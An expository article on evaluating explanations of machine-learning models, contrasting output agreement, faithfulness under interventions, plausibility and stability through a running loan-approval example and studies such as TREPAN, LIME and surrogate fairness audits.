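# Output agreement and faithfulness: four ways to compare an explanation with a model

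## Four ways to compare an explanation with a model

A machine-learning model is a computer system that learns from examples how to turn an input into an output. The model is usually written f, the input x and the output f(x). For a spam filter, x is an email and f(x) is "spam" or "not spam". For a language model, x is a piece of text and f(x) is the text the model produces next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the steps from x to f(x) by adjusting the model's internal numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone why a filter marked one email as spam and not another.

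Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, try to fill that gap with explanations. An explanation is any account of why the model gives the outputs it gives, such as a simpler model, a set of scores, a highlighted passage, a map of internal parts, or a paragraph of prose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that regulators see explanations as a way to audit algorithms for safety and fairness, and that companies want them for overseeing their own products. Both uses depend on the explanation being right. One can check this in several ways: compare the explanation's outputs with the model's, compare its predictions about a change with the change's actual effect, ask a reader whether it is convincing, or rerun the procedure that produced it and see whether the result is the same. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another.

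The input distribution is the range of inputs used for a comparison, along with how often each occurs. If the comparison uses last year's loan applications, an application unlike any of them, such as one from a country where the lender has never done business, is off-distribution. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, or to a part inside the model, that keeps everything else the same. For example, someone could change the postcode on one application and run the model again. Observing that applicants from some postcodes get more approvals is not an intervention, because those applicants may also differ from the others in many other ways.

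### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications on file, and its model receives two yes/no inputs for each. The postcode group is "yes" if the applicant lives in one of a set of postcodes, and the income band is "yes" if the applicant earns more than some threshold. People with higher incomes tend to live near one another, so the two inputs match for 950 of the 1,000 applications.

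| Postcode group | Income band | Applicants | Model's output | Output under the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 475 | approve | approve |
| no | no | 475 | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | 25 | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | 25 | refuse | approve |

The model approves applicants based on postcode alone. An analyst who cannot see inside the model says that it approves applicants in the higher income band. This is an easy mistake to make if, for instance, the analyst's file has a column for income but none for postcode.

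### What each form of explanation asserts

The analyst's income rule is a small surrogate model. A surrogate, written g, is a simpler model that someone trains to imitate f and then uses to explain f. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented an early and influential kind. Its algorithm, TREPAN, queries a trained neural network and uses the outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an output. Some surrogates cover the whole model and others only the neighbourhood of a single input. Someone who offers a surrogate as an explanation claims that g and f give similar outputs and also that the tests in g correspond to what f's outputs depend on.

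An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. For the lending model, it might score income 1 and postcode 0. Software often displays these scores as a heat-map, with the high-scoring words or pixels in a stronger colour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps as testable claims that some parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others. Unlike a surrogate, an attribution produces no output of its own. Subhash and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to keep the features the attribution ranks highly, reset the others to a baseline value, and run the original model on the result.

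A rationale is a cruder explanation. It is a subset of the input, such as certain words in a review, offered as the reason for the output, without scores. It implies that the decision depended on those words and that the rest of the review mattered little.

A neural network passes its input through many small computing units, usually in layers. A circuit is a subset of the network's internal parts that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, while the other parts contribute little. The natural way to test this claim is to alter internal parts as well as inputs.

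The last kind of explanation is the self-explanation, a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. The claim is that the considerations in the text produced the answer, but the form of the text does not guarantee this. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about an older arrangement, in which developers train a separate text generator on example explanations and attach it to a model. The generator learns to write text that looks like an explanation, so its output may well be convincing without reflecting the model's decision.

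### The four relations

Output agreement is how often, or how closely, the explanation's predictions match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. In the lending example, the income rule and the model give the same output for 950 of 1,000 applicants, so agreement is 95%. That figure applies only to the full set of applicants, and agreement is zero on the 50 whose postcode and income differ.

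Faithfulness under interventions is how well the explanation predicts what happens to the model's output when someone deliberately changes an input or, for a circuit, an internal part. Flipping only each applicant's postcode switches the model's output every time, but the income rule predicts no change. Flipping only income never changes the output, but the rule predicts a switch. The rule is therefore wrong on all 2,000 flips.

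The comparison has to be between changes in output, because the outputs after a flip can mislead. Consider one of the 25 applicants with postcode "yes" and income "no". The model approves the applicant, while the income rule refuses. When the postcode is flipped, the model also refuses, so the two outputs now agree. The rule still got the response wrong, because it predicted no change and the model's output changed.

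Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They concede that the field has no agreed account of what a model's reasoning process is or of how to compare two such processes. The narrower definition is easier to test because an experimenter can record a model's responses to a change, but it leaves out some of what people hoped the word would cover.

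Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, or how closely it resembles the reasons a human would give. A loan officer who reads that the model approves people with higher incomes will probably find this sensible, because income affects whether someone can repay. The true explanation, that the model uses only the postcode, would seem odd or alarming to the same officer. So the false explanation is more plausible than the true one.

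Run-to-run stability is how similar the explanations are to one another when someone repeats the procedure with another random seed (the starting number for a program's random choices), another sample or a retrained model. If the analyst's file lacks the postcode column, a second run on a fresh sample of similar applicants will very likely produce the income rule again.

| Relation | One side of the comparison | The other side | The income rule |
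|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Outputs that the explanation predicts | The model's outputs on the same inputs | 950 matches in 1,000 (95%) |
| Faithfulness under interventions | The response that the explanation predicts to a deliberate change | The response that the model shows | 0 correct predictions in 2,000 single flips |
| Plausibility | The explanation | A reader's judgement, or the reasons a person would give | Sensible to a loan officer |
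| Run-to-run stability | The explanation from one run | The explanation from another run | A rerun can return it |

Only the first two rows involve the model's behaviour. A reader can judge plausibility without running the model, and two explanations can match each other perfectly while both are wrong about the model. Output agreement covers only the model's outputs on unmodified inputs. Finding out what those outputs depend on requires changing something, such as the input.

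### Unsettled names

Papers use these names inconsistently, especially "fidelity" and "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg list terms that others have used for faithfulness or something near it, including accountability, trustworthiness, descriptive accuracy, transparency, robustness and fidelity. Later in the same paper, they use fidelity in a more specific sense. When the explanation is itself a model that can make decisions, fidelity is the degree to which it mimics the original model's decisions, measured as an accuracy score, which is output agreement.

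The two uses are linked by the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Anyone who accepts this assumption can treat a mimicry score as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work in the field relies on it. They state it explicitly so that others can examine it, and leave the question of whether it is valid to later work.

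Subhash and colleagues surveyed the formulas used to score explanations and repeatedly found that researchers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They group "faithfulness" and "fidelity" together as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision-making process, and report two kinds of measurement. For explanations that can produce outputs, such as surrogates, researchers mostly measure how closely those outputs approximate the model's. For attributions, researchers mostly perturb the features the explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes.

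The same income explanation can get very different scores depending on how it is written. Written as a surrogate ("approve if income is high"), it gets the first kind of test and matches the model 95% of the time. Written as an attribution (all the weight on income, none on postcode), it gets the second kind, and flipping income changes the model's output for none of the 1,000 applicants. Both scores have the same name, but the first is very good and the second is the worst possible.

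"Stability" has a similar but milder problem. Several of the measures that Subhash and colleagues collect under robustness, including one called local stability, record how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Run-to-run stability is about how much it changes when the procedure is repeated on the same input. A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

The experiment behind a score is therefore a much better guide to its meaning than its label. If the researchers ran a surrogate and a model on the same test set and counted how often their outputs matched, they measured output agreement, whatever they called it.

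### The 1995 criteria

The practice of grading explanations on several separate counts is older than the current vocabulary. It took shape in work on rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into a surrogate, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the methods then available and judged the quality of the rules by accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. They restated these criteria in a later book chapter, *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (2001), which credits Towell and Shavlik with a first version in 1993. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called the list the prevailing framework in the area. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*,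 still include all four criteria in their review of 89 papers and add completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover.

Accuracy is the percentage of unseen examples that the rules classify correctly. It compares the rules with the truth, so it is not one of the four relations. For the lender, it would mean checking the income rule against who repaid. Zhou showed that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network makes a mistake, a rule can reproduce it, which lowers accuracy, or correct it, which lowers fidelity. He proposed choosing between the two according to the purpose of the rules. Someone who wants a good, readable classifier should drop fidelity as a criterion, and someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy. In the second case, Zhou argued, rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they cannot show how the network works.

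Fidelity, as people calculate it, corresponds to output agreement. In the 2001 chapter's more ambitious description, a rule set has high fidelity if it can mimic the network's behaviour "by capturing all of the information embodied in the ANN" (artificial neural network). The chapter then gives the calculation in parentheses, as percentage agreement on a test set. A rule set can score well on this calculation without capturing all of that information. The income rule, for example, scores 95% but doesn't include postcode, the only input the model uses.

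Consistency is an earlier form of run-to-run stability, and it has two definitions. In Zhou's account of the 1995 framework, consistency requires that rules from different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, credit that definition to the 1995 survey and write it as the probability that the trees from all the sessions agree. The 2001 chapter instead calls an algorithm consistent if different runs on the same trained network and test set generate the same rule set. Suppose one run gives the income rule and another gives the postcode rule. The algorithm fails the 2001 definition because the two rules name different inputs. If consistency means matching classifications, it is 95%, because the rules classify 950 of the 1,000 applicants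 alike. Each training session also produces a new network, so a difference between explanations from different sessions might reflect a real difference between the networks.

Comprehensibility is a measure of an explanation's size, based on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Unlike plausibility, it is measured without readers. "Approve if income is high" and "approve if the postcode is in the group" are equally comprehensible by this measure because each is one rule with one condition, but a loan officer would find the first far more believable.

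None of the four criteria, as researchers calculate them, involves changing an input and comparing the predicted response with the real one. Faithfulness under interventions has no counterpart on the 1995 list, and people have tended to use fidelity instead. Schaaf and colleagues, who train networks to be easier for small decision trees to imitate, write that the higher the fidelity, the more reliable the conclusions drawn from the tree. This is fair for conclusions about the network's outputs on inputs like those in the test set, but it can fail badly for conclusions about what to change. Subhash and colleagues mention a loan applicant who wants to know what to do differently. To be useful to that applicant, an explanation must list only features that would alter the decision. The 475 applicants with "no" on both inputs are in that position. If they all acted on the income rule and raised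 their earnings above the threshold without moving house, the model would refuse all 475 again.

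## Output agreement: how it is measured and what it supports

The income rule would mislead a refused applicant, but it is still useful to know that it matches the lender's model on 950 of 1,000 applications. How an analyst can use that figure depends on the formula and inputs used to calculate it.

### The formulas

For outputs that are categories, such as approve and refuse, output agreement is a simple proportion:

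$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

N is the number of test inputs, and each term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

Some models output a number, such as a price, and exact matches are then rare. Researchers instead measure how far apart the two numbers are. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) lists R² as a widely used measure for such models:

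$$R^2(f,g) = 1-\frac{\text{mean of }(f(x)-g(x))^2}{\text{variance of }f(x)}$$

An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than repeating the model's average output. Because the formula divides by the variance of the model's outputs, the score depends heavily on how varied the test inputs are. Suppose a model values houses and a surrogate typically misses its valuations by £10,000. If the valuations in the test set have a standard deviation of £50,000, R² is 0.96. If the houses are more similar and the standard deviation is £12,500, the same errors give an R² of 0.36.

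*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all explanations as surrogates and defines an interpretability task by three choices: the distribution of queries, the set of admissible surrogates and the measure of discrepancy. For output agreement, the queries are inputs to the model. Readers need to know all three choices to interpret a score, because a different choice can change the score even when the model stays the same.

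### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1995) scored TREPAN's trees by the share of test examples on which a tree's output matched the model's, and they called this share fidelity. Later work still uses this definition, and Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite the 1995 paper for it in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*.

An ordinary tree-learning program chooses each test using only the training examples that reach that point in the tree. Fewer examples reach each new level, so tests near the bottom are based on very little data. TREPAN avoids this problem by inventing more inputs and having the network label them. It draws a value for each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, and the resulting input must satisfy the tests higher up the branch. In the experiments, TREPAN considered a combined total of at least 1,000 training examples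 and invented inputs before choosing each test.

It also expands the unfinished branch with the highest score first. A branch's score is the fraction of inputs that reach it multiplied by the fraction of those that the tree currently labels differently from the network. A branch that 10% of inputs reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05, so it comes before one that 40% reach with 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04. A branch stops growing when nearly all the inputs reaching it very probably get the same label from the network, and each tree in the experiments had at most 15 tests. A test can combine several conditions, for instance by requiring that at least two of three hold.

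Craven and Shavlik ran TREPAN on four datasets, and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
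| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

On the promoter data, the trees matched the true labels 87.6% of the time and the network's predictions 85.7% of the time, so a surrogate can agree with the true labels more often than with the model it approximates.

The fidelity scores come from real test examples, but the inputs TREPAN invents can be quite unlike real ones. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it loses any link between features that the branch's tests do not impose. In the lender's file, half the applicants have "yes" for each input, so separate draws would give a mismatched pair about 50% of the time instead of 5%.

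Craven and Shavlik noted that a tree may have to be very large to match some networks closely. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this as a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity and its fidelity, and add a third factor, coverage, which is the range of inputs the surrogate applies to. Reducing the coverage makes it easier to find a surrogate that is both simple and close to the model.

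### LIME: agreement around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reduced coverage to the neighbourhood of a single input. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), treats the model as a black box and needs only its outputs. To explain why a model rated one product review as positive, LIME works as follows:

1. It rewrites the review as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word that is present. For an image, each entry stands for a patch of similar pixels, and a 0 means that the patch is greyed out.
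2. It makes thousands of altered copies. For each one, it picks a random number of the review's words at random, keeps those and drops the rest.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, such as the probability of "positive".
4. It gives each copy z a weight for its closeness to the original x, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An identical copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ about 0.37 and a copy at distance 2σ about 0.02.
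5. It fits a linear model g, which adds up a score for each word that is present, by making the following quantity as small as it can:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros for copy z. The sum is a weighted squared error, so a lower value means closer agreement. Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, which is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so LIME approximates it by picking K words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most scores to zero, and then fitting their scores by least squares. The user sees the words and their scores. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different words and scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

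Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that this cannot work in some cases. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason. A model can also be so irregular near the input that no short linear formula fits it. They suggested showing the user an estimate of the fit on the altered copies, which would catch many of these failures. But even a good estimate describes the model's outputs on reviews with words missing, which customers rarely write.

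Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models they could interpret directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each model used at most 10 words for any review. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This is better evidence about a model's reasons than any fit score, but it comes from models that people can interpret without LIME.

### What a high score supports

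If the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, agreement estimates how often the surrogate will correctly predict the model's outputs on new inputs. With 950 matches in 1,000, the long-run rate is probably between 93.6% and 96.4% (a 95% confidence interval). Someone who can't run the model, or finds it expensive to run, can use the surrogate instead and expect its predictions to be correct at about that rate.

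Agreement also limits how much some summary figures can differ. If a surrogate and a model agree on 95% of cases, their overall approval rates are at most five percentage points apart, because only the cases where they disagree can create a difference. The same limit applies to their accuracies. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's trees disagreed with the networks on 5.9% of examples, and the two differed in accuracy by 2.7 points.

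These limits apply to the test set as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the global match is perfect. At 95% agreement, all the mismatches can fall on one small group, as they do for the income rule.

### Agreement within groups

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether surrogates match a model equally well for different groups of people. They used four standard datasets from fairness research. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on half of each dataset, fit explanations on another 30%, and kept 10% for the final test. Two of the explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, were local. SHAP divides an output among the features using a formula from game theory. The other two methods, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (a sum of curves, one per feature), imitated the whole model.

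Their main measure was the shortfall, meaning how far agreement for the worst-matched group falls below the average. These are the shortfalls for the neural networks, in percentage points:

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law students: passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
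| Intensive-care patients: death | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendants: reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Balagopalan and colleagues reported overall agreement above 84% in their tests of local methods, but this average did not reveal a 21-point shortfall. The shortfall varied with both the method and the data, and half the datasets had hardly any.

The worst-matched group isn't always the smallest. On the income data, LIME's agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes but was only 6.9 points below average for the worse-matched sex, which must therefore make up about two-thirds of the records.

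SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's exact output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as people often do with such methods to keep explanations short.

A surrogate can mislead someone who uses it to check a model for discrimination. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outputs. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the surrogate's gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. Suppose a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a surrogate switches 5% of group A from approve to refuse and 5% of group B from refuse to approve. The surrogate agrees with the model 95% of the time in both groups, but it approves 55% of group A and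 45% of group B, so the 20-point gap looks like a 10-point gap. An auditor who compared only the agreement scores would miss this because the scores are identical, so the comparison also has to include the direction of the errors.

Training the explanations with extra weight on the examples a first attempt got wrong reduced LIME's gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training the decision trees on equal numbers of examples from each group mostly made little difference.

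The researchers also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and estimated that unequal agreement could lead to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law-school applicants. They took the officer's error rates from studies of a different task, so the figure is more of an illustration than a forecast.

Besides dividing the test set into groups, one can alter its inputs. In 2020, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a measure that compares a surrogate's agreement on the original inputs with its agreement on slightly altered copies. A large drop suggests that the surrogate is fitted to quirks of the test inputs. The catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, includes this measure.

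### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the opaque model on every input, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So an explanation that people use alongside an opaque model must differ from it on some inputs. Rudin added that if a readable explanation matched everywhere, the original would have been interpretable in the first place.

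She then considered an explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time. A user who can't tell when the explanation is wrong has no good reason to trust it or the model. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended using a readable model from the start. Her example was a three-rule model that predicts reoffending using only age and past crimes, and is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

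The argument that a simple surrogate must fail somewhere seems right, but it doesn't establish how often, and one failure in a million matters less than one in ten. The argument about trust depends on whether the user can spot the failures, which is often easy for outputs. The model has already produced its output, so the user can run the surrogate on the same case and discard the explanation if the two disagree. The user has no equivalent check for the other 90% of cases, where the outputs match but may do so for different reasons. Rudin raised that problem too, and called it the more important one.

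Several philosophers have replied that science works well with models that are not strictly true. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares methods like LIME to idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it. He concludes that an explanation can give adequate understanding without perfect fidelity or an algorithm similar to the model's. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a readable model trained directly on data is also a simplification, of the world rather than of another model, and that people accept it if it is close enough.

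The comparison helps most where someone knows the limits of the idealization. Engineers can use the ideal gas law safely because they know that it breaks down at high pressure. An overall agreement score doesn't show where an explanation breaks down, although separate scores for groups or regions of the data partly do. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* makes its defence conditional on the imperfections being "properly bounded and validated".

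*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) relies more on evidence about users. It cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs. It also cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heat-maps. But it reports contrary studies too, including one in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse. The heat-map result is only indirect evidence about agreement, since heat-maps have no agreement score.

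Both sides accept that an imperfect surrogate can be informative. Rudin proposed replacing the word "explanation" with "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and described such summaries as useful. The two sides still disagree about whether a summary should be called an explanation, and whether it is good enough for decisions about parole or medical treatment.

### Agreement with the model and success at the task

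People sometimes assume that a surrogate with high agreement has also captured what makes the model good at its job. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with linear surrogates of neural networks. The paper defines a linearity score, λ(f), which is the R² between a network and the linear model that best imitates it:

$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

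This is the formula for numerical agreement with g restricted to linear models. A score near 1 means a linear model reproduces nearly all the variation in the network's outputs. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network, a linear surrogate to imitate it, and a baseline linear model that learned directly from the true answers.

The first check used an artificial curve, x·sin(x) with some noise. The network fitted it well, with an R² of 0.98 against the true values. Both linear models scored about −0.01, and λ was also −0.01, as expected for a network that has learned a curve a straight line can't fit.

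On a dataset of medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, so the surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs. Against the true costs, the network's R² was 0.87, the simple baseline's was 0.78, and the surrogate's was 0.67. Missing that 8% was enough for the surrogate to lose the network's whole advantage over the baseline.

A linear surrogate can't beat the best linear model of the same data, so it was bound to lose the network's gain from nonlinear patterns, however high λ was. The surrogate also did worse than the baseline, which is a more surprising and less secure result. If both were exact least-squares fits on one large sample, their scores could differ only through a linear trend in the network's own errors. A difference of 0.11 would mean that correcting this trend raised the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe for data like these. Some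 of the shortfall probably comes from how the samples were split or the surrogate was fitted.

Eshbaugh also trained models on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested them on the top and bottom tenths. Agreement (λ) was about 0.65 in the middle and at the top, but fell to 0.289 at the bottom. The surrogate's typical error on the true prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 smaller at the top. The surrogate was therefore the better predictor at the top, even though λ was almost the same as in the middle. λ cannot show this change because it is calculated without the true prices.

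### Agreement as a test of concept explanations

Researchers have recently begun applying surrogate scores to explanations that aren't surrogates. A concept-based explanation of an image classifier describes an output in terms of concepts, such as wheels or fur. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal representation and has an importance score for each class.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) proposes a measure called SURF. The paper defines faithfulness as the discrepancy between the model's output and the output that a surrogate computes from the explanation, so SURF measures output agreement. Its surrogate multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its importance and adds up the results for each class. The surrogate is deliberately simple because a reader has to do roughly the same calculation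 mentally to get from the explanation to the output.

Kumar and Ahuja score the result by the average error in the raw class scores and by the error in the class probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They count errors on every class because matching the top class alone can be misleading. To show this, they took a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's own final layer, and replaced its importance scores with random numbers. The surrogate still picked the network's top class 97.5% of the time, but its probability error was 0.862. A surrogate can rank a class narrowly first while giving it only a small fraction of the probability that the network gave it. An older measure, which ignored the importance scores, still gave the altered explanation a perfect result.

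They then tested seven existing methods on an object-recognition network. The one with the highest top-class agreement, 99.7%, had a probability error of 0.384. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal activity using a small number of active features, had the lowest probability error, 0.195. Kumar and Ahuja concluded that none of the seven was faithful. A large discrepancy shows that an explanation, read in this simple way, fails to account for the network's outputs, but a small one would show only that the calculation from concepts to outputs is accurate on the images tested. SURF also covers only the network's final layer, so it does not show how the earlier layers compute the concepts.

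## Why matching outputs does not show matching dependence on inputs

Few analysts want an agreement score for its own sake. Someone who finds that the income rule matches the lender's model on 95% of applications usually wants to conclude that the model relies on income. The argument runs as follows:

1. The income rule and the model give the same output on nearly all the applications on file.
2. Models that give the same outputs use the same reasoning.
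3. The income rule uses income and ignores postcode.
4. Therefore the model uses income and ignores postcode.

The analyst can check line 1 by counting matches and line 3 by reading the rule. People seldom state line 2, which is one half of the "if and only if" assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg made explicit and named the Model Assumption. That assumption combines a safe claim with a doubtful one.

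If models always give the same output for the same input, models with the same reasoning make the same predictions. A surrogate whose decisions differ from the model's therefore does not fully share its reasoning, so low agreement is evidence against the surrogate. But models can make the same predictions without sharing their reasoning, so the analyst cannot infer shared reasoning from high agreement. In the lender's file, the postcode rule and the income rule give the same output for 950 applicants while using different inputs.

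The Model Assumption also does not specify which inputs the predictions must match on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates functional equivalence, where g(x) = f(x) for every input in the domain of interest, from empirical fidelity, which covers a finite set of points. Functional equivalence would justify the analyst's conclusion about inputs, although two programs can reach identical outputs by different internal steps. But an agreement score measures empirical fidelity, and a test set may contain few or none of the inputs on which two rules give different outputs.

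### When agreement carries over to changed inputs

Suppose someone changes an input x into x′, for example by switching an applicant's postcode. If the model f and the surrogate g agree on both x and x′, then g predicts the model's response to the change exactly, whatever rule g uses. So a surrogate that agrees with the model on every input on file, and on every input the interventions can produce from them, correctly predicts the effects of all those interventions. The lender's model has only four possible inputs, so an analyst could check a surrogate on all of them by running the model four times. The income rule matches the model on two of the four.

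Nobody can run a large model on every input, but a surrogate's disagreement on changed inputs has an upper limit that depends on how common those inputs were to begin with. Let P(x) be the frequency of input x in the test set and Q(x) its frequency after the intervention. Suppose that no input becomes more than K times as frequent, so Q(x) ≤ K·P(x) for every x. If D is the set of inputs on which f and g disagree, then

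$$Q(D)=\sum_{x\in D}Q(x)\;\le\;K\sum_{x\in D}P(x)=K\cdot P(D)$$

Disagreement can therefore grow at most K-fold. Flipping the postcode of every applicant does the following to the lender's file:

| Postcode group | Income band | Applicants before | Applicants after | Model and income rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 475 | 25 | match |
| no | no | 475 | 25 | match |
| yes | no | 25 | 475 | differ |
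| no | yes | 25 | 475 | differ |

The mismatched pairs go from 5% of the file to 95%, so K = 0.95/0.05 = 19. Disagreement can therefore rise from 5% to at most 19 × 5% = 95%, and it does. The rule can be wrong about a response only if it disagrees with the model before or after the flip, so the share of wrong responses is at most 5% + 95% = 100%. The income rule reaches that 100% too.

To guarantee at most 5% disagreement after the flips, a surrogate could have no more than two mismatches in the original 1,000 applications, because three could become 57. The requirement is much looser if the two inputs are unrelated. If each of the four combinations made up a quarter of the file, flipping every postcode would leave the mix unchanged, so K would be 1 and a surrogate with 95% agreement would be wrong about at most 10% of responses. The income rule would match only half the applications in that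 file. A strong link between inputs therefore raises both K and the score of a rule that uses the wrong input.

If the changed inputs never occur in the test set, K is infinite and even 100% agreement guarantees nothing about them. This is common with text and images, where most altered copies match nothing in the test set. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) proves a general version. Suppose the data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, as pairs of equal numbers fill only the diagonal of a square. For any function f in a sufficiently flexible class, and any region away from the slice, the class contains another function that equals f on all the data but differs from it in that region. The proof adds a smooth bump to f inside the region, which contains no data. Limiting the class to simpler functions can remove the ambiguity, but the conclusion then depends on the model satisfying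 those limits.

The remedy is to include the changed inputs in the data. McCormick simulated Gregor Mendel's pea-plant crosses and trained 60 small networks to predict the offspring's appearance from the parents'. When the training data came only from crosses between round-yellow plants, the networks gave inconsistent answers about a cross between a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green plant. On average, they gave round-yellow offspring a probability of nearly half, when the correct figure is a quarter. Among the best-scoring networks, the total gap between a network's four probabilities and the group's mean averaged 0.095. When the data included labeled examples from other crosses, this gap fell to 0.029 and the predictions were close to the right answer.

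### Close outputs and different slopes

Number-valued outputs raise a further problem, even without any gap in the data. Take any smooth function f and add a very fine ripple:

$$g(x)=f(x)+\varepsilon\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad g'(x)=f'(x)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

With ε = 0.01, the two outputs differ by at most 0.01 at every x, but their slopes differ by up to 100. Making ε smaller brings the outputs closer together but increases the maximum difference between their slopes.

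How much this affects an explanation depends on the size of the change in x. When x moves from one value to another, g predicts the change in f to within 0.02, since each end adds an error of at most 0.01. That is accurate enough for an applicant who wants to know what a £5,000 pay rise would do. But the ripple repeats about every 0.0006, so the slope of g at a single point is almost no guide to the slope of f there. Attribution methods that score each feature by the slope of the output at the input being explained could therefore give f and g completely different scores.

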